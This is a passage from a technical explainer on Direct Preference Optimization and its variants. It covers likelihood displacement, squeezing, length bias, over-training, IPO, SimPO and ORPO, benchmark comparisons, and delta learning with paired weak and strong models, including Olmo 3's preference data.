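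Real training also updates the token vectors, which pushes the chosen token's probability up directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues proved that this probability rises less, or falls more, when the chosen token's vector is more similar to the rejected token's, and when other likely tokens have vectors that point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one.

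### A score for finding harmful pairs

With longer responses, the hidden vectors at every position matter too. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

```
CHES = S_w · S_l − S_w · S_w
```

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, in which case the analysis predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

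They tested the prediction on UltraFeedback by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell. Chosen responses became much less likely in the highest-scoring set and more likely in the lowest-scoring one. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

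In their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues took models that already refused most of a set of unsafe prompts and sampled two responses to each prompt. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, using a judge model to label the responses and a reward model to break ties. They then ran DPO on these pairs to make the models refuse more often. Instead, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

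For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble the preference for "No" over "Never", and some of the probability that the refusals lost went to harmful answers. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the damage and made the models refuse more often than before. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well.

### Pushing down unlikely responses

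Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another explanation, which starts from the rejected response. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of one token by gradient steps on the logits. With a step of size η, that token's logit falls by η(1 − p), where p is its probability. Every other token's logit rises by η times its own probability, so the most likely token gets the biggest lift. With η = 1:

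| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
| Second | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| Third | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability was already below 0.01, so most of the top token's 0.09 gain came from the two tokens in between. The third token's probability halved, even though that token could belong to a good answer. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and the model strongly favours one alternative. Both conditions are common when another model wrote the rejected response.

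They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrasings of both all became less likely. The lost probability went to the model's most likely token at each position, and the combined log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A string of most likely tokens isn't necessarily a good answer, and a model that gives them too much probability may start repeating phrases. Most DPO runs use far fewer than eight passes, so this is an extreme case.

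Their remedy is to include the rejected responses in SFT, so that these responses are no longer so unlikely when DPO starts to push them down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that also take images, and traces it to rejected responses that are too easy to rule out. DPO's gradient weight becomes small for pairs with such responses, but often not small enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead of the loss, to limit movement in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

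### What this means for near-identical synthetic pairs

The two mechanisms have different implications for pairs like Llama's politeness edits, which differ by only a word or two.

Squeezing should be weak at the first word that differs, because both responses have the same context there. Pushing one word down raises the probabilities of other tokens, pushing the other word up lowers them, and the two effects cancel. After that word the contexts differ, so the effects cancel only approximately. The hidden-vector problem remains even at the first differing word. If the edit replaces "can" with "could", training moves the model along the difference between two very similar words, and that direction may have little to do with politeness.

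CHES also suggests that near-identical responses risk displacement. A pair of identical responses scores zero. If the vectors S_w and S_l have equal norms, zero is also the highest possible score, so a near-copy ranks close to the top among such pairs. Edit distance failed to predict displacement on UltraFeedback, but independent models wrote most of those responses, so few pairs there differ by a single word. It would be safest to compute CHES for the politeness data and to log the chosen response's reward separately.

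Two sentences can have nearly identical wording but differ clearly in quality, as "He goes to the stupid park" and the original do. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested pairs of almost equal quality. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them automatically. One dataset paired the best translation with the worst, and another also included the pair with the closest scores. Adding the close pairs made DPO's translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model, and close pairs hurt summarisation too. The close pairs also kept the policy nearer the reference, as theory predicts, because the ideal margin on a true tie is zero.

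The usual response is to drop such pairs, as the developers of Llama 3 did. Chen and colleagues instead gave ties their own probability. In one of their two versions, for a reward margin m, the model assigns

```
p(y_w wins) = σ(m − α)
p(tie)      = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α)
```

With α = log 3, two equally good responses tie half the time. Training on a tie then pulls the margin towards zero, and adding ties no longer harmed the results.

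### Keeping the chosen response likely

A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a fault. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a reason to expect one. If SFT used the chosen responses, they resemble samples from the reference model. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

```
E[ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ),   y from π_ref
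```

This is zero at the start and can't be positive, so almost any change to the policy lowers it. As the chosen responses became less likely in their experiments, quality first rose and then fell. DPO has improved many chat models despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in those models. It is harmful, however, when safety data pairs two refusals for each prompt.

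The simplest repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen response:

```
L = L_DPO − λ · log π_θ(y_w|x)
```

For policies A and B above, DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal strength, 0.045. Setting λ to 0.01 raises the upward push to 0.055 and does not change the downward push. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term also stopped the collapse, but filtering by CHES raised refusal rates more.

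DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model:

```
L = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )
                  − λ · max( 0, log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_w|x) ) ) ] )
```

With λ = 5, policy A still has a loss of 0.598, but policy B's loss rises to 0.854, above its value before training. Cal-DPO gives each response its own target by adding squared penalties that pull the log-ratio towards 1/(2β) for the chosen response and −1/(2β) for the rejected one.

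### Length

DPO also tends to make responses longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that responses kept growing throughout training, even after their win rate had stopped rising.

Responses grow longer partly because labellers prefer longer answers, and summing the log-probabilities over tokens adds to the effect. A small change in the stop token's probability can change response length a lot. For example, if that probability is 1% at every position, responses average 100 tokens, and halving it doubles the average to 200. The policy can also write responses longer than any in its training data.

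Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward of a model's own summaries. Length was a much better predictor for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than for those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and it was also a better predictor when the policy had to stay close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one that can't move far from the reference model, learns the simplest feature first.

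One repair subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward before solving for the best policy. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, and the loss becomes

```
L = −log σ( m + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|) )
```

where m is the usual reward margin. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer. The extra term is 1, so the gradient weight starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5, because length already explains part of the preference. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73.

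*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the likelihood of a response depends on its length. Models trained with its method gave responses that were 10% to 40% shorter than those from existing methods and scored better.

In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, the model trained with a length penalty won more length-corrected comparisons than ordinary DPO, but did worse when both stayed close to the reference model. Its quality still declined when training moved it too far from the reference.

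### Over-training

Rafailov and colleagues found that too much optimisation harms DPO's output, as it does in RLHF, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, an older method with a hinge loss. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

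Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With a small β, most runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the win rates well:

```
R = d · (a − b · log d),   d = √KL
```

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large. A policy whose KL divergence is about 7.4 times that of the best policy has therefore lost its entire gain. A plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the rise and fall of R more than this exact curve.

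Among models of the same size, the usual training metrics (the loss and the share of pairs ranked correctly) had no clear relationship with the win rate. It's therefore better to save several checkpoints during the first pass, generate answers from each and compare the answers.

A policy can get worse while fitting the preferences better if the pairs leave out some responses, like response C in the derivation. Training for longer or on more pairs does not help if those responses are still missing.

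The best stopping point varies. Zephyr used three passes over the data, while *Tulu 3* got better results from one. Testing on Pythia models and short summaries may also exaggerate the problem. The decline was smaller at 6.9 billion parameters, and there was little or none with IPO.

### One label per pair

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They object that DPO, which is meant to keep the policy near the reference, stops doing so when one response in a pair always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β.

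Most datasets look like this even when people disagree, because each pair usually has only one label. RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what the methods maximise. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred. On that scale, going from 99% to 99.9% counts for almost six times as much as going from 50% to 60%. IPO maximises the probability itself, minus the KL penalty, which makes the first of these gains much smaller than the second. Its loss is

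```
L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²
h     = log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )
```

This has a finite target. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio should rise by 5, and going past 5 costs as much as falling short. For two responses that start out equally likely, where the first always wins, the best policies are:

| β | Probability of the winner, DPO | Probability of the winner, IPO |
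|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.512 |

A value of β chosen for one version of IPO can't be reused unchanged in another. The original loss has a target of ½ for β·h, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) and Rafailov and colleagues both use a target of 1, so the same β lets the policy move twice as far in their versions.

The original tests of IPO used three or four abstract options and no language model, and one of them trained for 18,000 steps. They show where DPO would end up if training continued indefinitely. A real run of one pass over the data stops long before that, and by then DPO's gradient weight has usually begun to slow training. The Pythia results are better evidence for IPO, since it stayed closer to the reference model there and deteriorated less than DPO.

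Label smoothing is a smaller change. Conservative DPO assumes that each label has a probability ε of being wrong:

```
L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)
```

The loss is now lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1 for ε = 0.27. DPO would have the same loss if many labellers had judged each pair and a fraction ε had disagreed with the recorded choice. This suits data with roughly even noise, but it uses the same ε for obvious choices and close ones.

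### SimPO and ORPO

SimPO removes the reference model and averages the log-probabilities over tokens:

```
L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )
```

With a target margin γ, the gradient weight drops below one half only when β times the chosen response's lead in average log-probability per token exceeds γ. Suppose the chosen response averages −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.6. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the value inside σ is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the weight is still above one half even though the model already ranks the pair correctly.

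SimPO has no reference model, so it needs less memory, and its loss depends on how likely the policy makes each response rather than how much that likelihood has changed. But nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to the model it started from. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that SimPO can never safely be trained to convergence and so depends on early stopping. The target margin γ doesn't prevent this, because the loss keeps falling after the margin exceeds γ.

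ORPO also drops the reference model, and merges SFT with preference tuning:

```
L_ORPO  = −log π_θ(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) )
odds(y) = π_θ(y|x) / (1 − π_θ(y|x))
```

In practice, π_θ here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because the odds of a whole response would be close to zero. If the means are 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the second term is 0.37 times λ. The first term of ORPO's loss keeps the chosen response likely, which helps prevent displacement.

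### Do the variants beat DPO?

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many variants of DPO into a taxonomy with four branches. Most papers that introduce a variant report an improvement over DPO, but they use different models, data and amounts of tuning. Two recent studies compare many methods under the same conditions.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, come closest to testing other methods against well-tuned DPO. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on chat data, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. They repeated the chat tests on Mistral 7B and ran maths tests on Qwen 2.5. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. ORPO improved when they added a separate SFT stage and a β parameter,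 both of which make it much more like DPO.

Whether a loss compares the two responses or scores each one separately mattered most. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO compare them, and did better than Cal-DPO and several others, which set a separate target for each response. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to prompt-specific biases. A comparison cancels anything that affects both responses equally, such as the partition function in DPO, but a loss with separate targets has to fit these shared effects. Cal-DPO's protection against displacement therefore seems to come with weaker performance.

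Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, kept the settings fixed and varied the loss. He trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs made from their own solutions to school maths problems, then tested them on GSM8K. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
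| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO goes from worst to best as the model grows. Li attributes this to model size, but the evidence is weak. The 3-billion-parameter model scored badly because it got the answer format wrong. Under more lenient scoring, it got 62.9% before any training. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's answers were unusually well formatted, so some of its lead may come from formatting.

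The SimPO settings Li lists, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, are also odd. With averaged log-probabilities, a typical chosen token would have to become about 148 times as likely as a typical rejected one before the margin reached the target. The gradient weight would have stayed near 0.62 throughout, so almost nothing would have slowed training down. That could explain the poor results for small models, but not why the same settings did best at 7 billion parameters.

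In a larger experiment, Li ran DPO and 19 alternatives five times each on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None beat DPO by a statistically significant amount, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO scored 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, but the difference was not significant because DPO's results varied a lot between runs and the test corrected for 19 comparisons. A variant as consistent as ORPO would have needed a gain of about six points to reach significance, so the experiment would have missed a real improvement of three or four points, which many developers would welcome.

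The differences also shrank outside the task Li trained on. Five methods, including SFT and a form of reinforcement learning, were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 points apart on MATH, a harder set of problems. Lambert likewise considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

These averages can hide the failures that the variants were designed to fix. For example, neither study's main tests would show that a model had stopped refusing dangerous requests, a problem that an added likelihood term or a CHES filter clearly helped with. For ordinary chat data, tuning DPO's learning rate, β and stopping point is likely to improve the model more than changing the loss. A new loss makes more sense when the logs or generated answers show a particular fault, such as refusals becoming less likely or responses getting steadily longer.

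## Which models should write the chosen and rejected responses

Opinion on which models should write the responses has changed twice. Early datasets relied on strong models for the chosen responses. In 2024, researchers began to favour responses sampled from the model being trained. In 2025, experiments showed that training on two responses worse than the model's own can still improve it, if one is clearly worse than the other.

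### A strong author for the chosen response

The first view carries over from SFT, where a model can't easily learn to write better than its examples. The data for Zephyr and Tülu 3 fit this view, since some of the responses came from much larger models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for it.

They work out what DPO learns when nobody assumes anything about the labels. Suppose that the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from π_l. If a pair contains responses a and b, the odds that a is the chosen one are

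```
[ π_w(a|x) / π_l(a|x) ]  /  [ π_w(b|x) / π_l(b|x) ]
```

This is a Bradley-Terry model in which each response's score is log(π_w/π_l). The policy that minimises the DPO loss is therefore

```
π_DPO(y|x)  ∝  π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)
```

DPO favours whatever is more typical of the chosen responses than of the rejected ones, whether or not it makes a response better.

If β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, π_ref and π_l cancel, and the best policy is π_w. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. But at the usual β of 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10, so the policy can move far past π_w.

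To test their view, they trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on UltraFeedback prompts. Each prompt had five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. AlpacaEval 2 is a win rate from an LLM judge, corrected for length:

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
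| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held nearly constant, while a wider gap added only about one point when the chosen responses were held constant.

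These effects are large, but they were measured on a test of chat. On the other four benchmarks, which cover maths, knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness, going from "low" to "best" added one to six points.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO cannot make a good response more likely if it never appears in the data. That result does not carry over to real language models, where all responses share the same parameters. In the displacement experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely, although "Yes" was in neither response.

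### Responses from the model itself

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies training methods by whether they sample new responses from the policy during training and whether they have a negative gradient, which actively lowers the probability of some responses. PPO has both properties, DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient, and SFT on preferred responses has neither.

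Tajwar and colleagues compared these methods on small artificial problems and on full-size language models. Methods with either property generally beat those with neither, and the two properties complemented each other. They explain this by how each method moves probability. SFT pushes up the probability of every good response in its data, so it spreads probability over many responses. On-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses can quickly concentrate it on a few good ones.

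The advantage is greatest when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. If the model already gives good responses a high probability, SFT may be enough.

For DPO, on-policy pairs have a further attraction, because rejected responses that the model might really write carry less risk of the squeezing effect.

Later experiments found exceptions. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compares two preference datasets for training Mistral-Base, a model with little post-training. One paired the best and worst of five responses from the model itself, and the other used responses from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Training on the stronger model's pairs gave a clearly better result. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned, the models' own pairs worked better.

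*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) explains such results with two stages of training. Responses from other models work better early, when the model being trained is still acquiring the preferences, and its own responses work better later, for refinement. The type of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy data mostly helps on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as maths, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing.

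A small share of on-policy responses may be enough. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of their data on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Increasing the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain.

They also found a case in which on-policy sampling almost turns DPO into SFT. Keep the chosen responses fixed, and sample every rejected response from the current policy. When β is small, the gradient weight stays near one half, so the average push on the rejected responses is proportional to

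```
E[ ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,   y from π_θ
```

On average, the downward pushes cancel because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves the SFT gradient on the chosen responses and a weak pull towards the reference model. In the experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT. Sampling only the rejected response from the policy therefore loses much of DPO's contrast between chosen and rejected responses, at least when β is small and the sampling is continuous.

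### Learning from two weak responses

SFT worked well in that experiment because the chosen responses were better than what the model could write. Geng and colleagues studied the opposite case, where the chosen responses are no better than the model's own and SFT on them would harm the model or have no effect. Their delta learning hypothesis is that such pairs can still improve the model, because it learns from the difference in quality, or delta, between the chosen and rejected responses.

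In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the remaining preference pairs, starting from the same original model, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

In a controlled test, they defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average before training:

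| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, equal | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The model never saw a preferred answer with more than three headings, yet after DPO it turned nearly every word into a heading. The reversed and equal pairs rule out the explanation that DPO has this effect whatever the pairs contain. The result also shows a danger of training on such pairs, because nothing in them limited how many headings the model learned to add, and it ended up writing answers nobody would want.

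The formula from Pan and colleagues explains how this can happen. Suppose that a model uses a table in 50% of its answers, the chosen author in 30% and the rejected author in 20%, and that the two authors are otherwise alike. SFT on the chosen answers moves the model towards 30%. DPO multiplies the model's odds of using a table by

```
( (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8) )^(1/β) = 1.71^(1/β)
```

The best policy uses a table in 63% of answers when β = 1 and in 99.5% when β = 0.1. Whether training increases or decreases table use depends only on which model uses more tables, the one that writes the chosen responses or the one that writes the rejected responses.

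General quality is harder to exaggerate than the number of headings. In a second test, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts, paired each answer with one from Llama 3.2 3B, and trained the larger model to prefer its own answers. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and training on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be noise, since the Tülu team saw differences of 0.3 between random seeds. The 1.1-point difference between normal and reversed pairs is better evidence.

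### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

Geng and colleagues ran their practical test on Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, using the prompts from its preference data. They replaced the large models that wrote the responses with two small ones, and instead of using GPT-4o's labels, they always preferred the larger model's response. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

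| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3's original data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

On the same benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.5, about the same as the model being trained, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored only 45.8. The recipe also matched the original data when used to train OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with the recipe and 54.8 with the original data.

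Qwen 2.5 3B was level with the Tülu model on average but scored far higher on MATH (63.1 against 31.2), so part of the gain there may be ordinary learning from a stronger teacher. The Llama pair is clearer evidence that a weaker model's answers can help. Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly below the Tülu model on GSM8K, but DPO on its answers still raised the Tülu model's score from 76.0 to 81.5.

Labelling the larger model's response as chosen was a good substitute for using a judge. These labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o lowered the average score from 63.4 to 62.9.

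### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each input x is a random vector, and its true label is 1 when θ* · x is positive and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of a classifier with weights θ depends only on its angle to θ*:

```
accuracy = 1 − arccos(α) / π,   α = cos(θ, θ*)
```

Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label y_c to the worse one's label y_r. The gradient of log p(y|x) is (y − σ(θ · x)) · x, so the student's own prediction cancels from the difference:

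```
∇log p(y_c|x) − ∇log p(y_r|x) = (y_c − y_r) · x
```

Averaged over inputs, this points in the direction θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖, where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the chosen and rejected teachers. Its component along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, even if both teachers are inaccurate.

The rest of that vector is noise from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, this noise usually has little to do with the student's errors, so moderate training helps. With too much training, the noise outweighs the improvement.

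For example, a student with α = 0.8 is 79.5% accurate, and teachers with α = 0.5 and α = 0.3 are 66.7% and 59.7% accurate. If all their errors are unrelated, the student can reach only 79.6%, even with the best stopping point. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of the noise cancels and the student can reach 88.5%. This may be one reason to take both models from the same family, although a language model is far more complicated than this example.

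### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between the paired models widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's original data followed the same trend.

Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse than it was before DPO. The chosen and rejected responses both lost probability in those runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good answers less likely.

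Chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was much weaker than the Tülu model being trained, brought smaller gains than the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the model writing the chosen responses was as good as the Tülu model, a better one added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model.

This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' results less than it first appears to. Their largest gains came on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge or problem-solving. Both groups also found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses stops helping at some point. A reasonable reading is that the model writing the chosen responses should be at least about as good as the student, the model writing the rejected ones should be clearly worse, and a stronger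 model for the chosen responses is worth using mainly when chat quality is the goal.

### The preference data for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning at full scale for Olmo 3, its family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

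The Instruct model's data had three parts:

- **Delta pairs (125,000).** Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, with no judge.
- **Judged pairs (125,000).** GPT-4.1 scored responses from a pool of models of many sizes.
- **Multi-turn pairs (10,000).** A model extended prompts into conversations, and the two versions differed only in the final answer.

For the judged pairs, the team first updated the UltraFeedback procedure with a better judge and newer models, but the resulting data was no better than OLMo 2's. They suspected that the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. They therefore included responses from weak models for every prompt and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, rather than picking it at random as was done for Zephyr.

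| Preference data for a 7B development model | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of pair complement each other. About two-thirds of the gain from combining them comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 with delta pairs alone to 66.9 with both kinds, so combining them may help less with other skills.

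In delta pairs, the chosen response also tends to be longer than the rejected one, because larger models write more. In a fifth of the pairs, it was at least 564 tokens longer. For the chat and multi-turn data, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less. This lowered some maths scores, but the team's own testers almost always preferred the shorter answers.

More data did not always help. Scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a maths competition were still rising at that point. Adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

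For the Think model, both Qwen models wrote out their reasoning as well. The following test on a 7-billion-parameter version separates DPO from imitation:

| | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, author of the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, author of the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

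SFT on the chosen responses lowered every score, even though a much stronger model than Olmo had written them. This result goes beyond the original hypothesis. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because Olmo had already trained on better examples. DPO's gains were mostly in maths, code and logic, and the instruction-following score fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The later reinforcement learning stage raised it above 79.7.

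### Where a single pair of models falls short

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that separates the two predicts the label. Curci and colleagues measure how well. Suppose that a feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share p_c of the chosen author's answers and p_r of the rejected author's. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, and tosses a coin when both answers have it or neither does, will be right with probability

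```
accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|
```

With shares of 70% and 20%, the guess is right 75% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't change this. It also doesn't help if their opposite habits cancel out across the dataset. If one of the two models uses lists more in maths and the other uses them more in chat, the model being trained can learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

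When many models write the responses, the same model sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so its habits predict the label less well. Some bias remains if better models share a habit, such as writing longer responses.

Curci and colleagues tested this with the prompts from OLMo 2's preference data. The original responses came from many models, and a judge had ranked them. The new ones came from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, with the larger model always preferred. Six models of between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters trained for 1,000 steps on each version. The figures are changes in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

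| Model in training | Many models and a judge | One pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.8 | +0.8 |

Four other pairs, from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, did little better on average. The gap was just as clear for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, for which the prompts were designed. The model gained 4.8 points with the original data but lost an average of 0.1 points with the single pairs.

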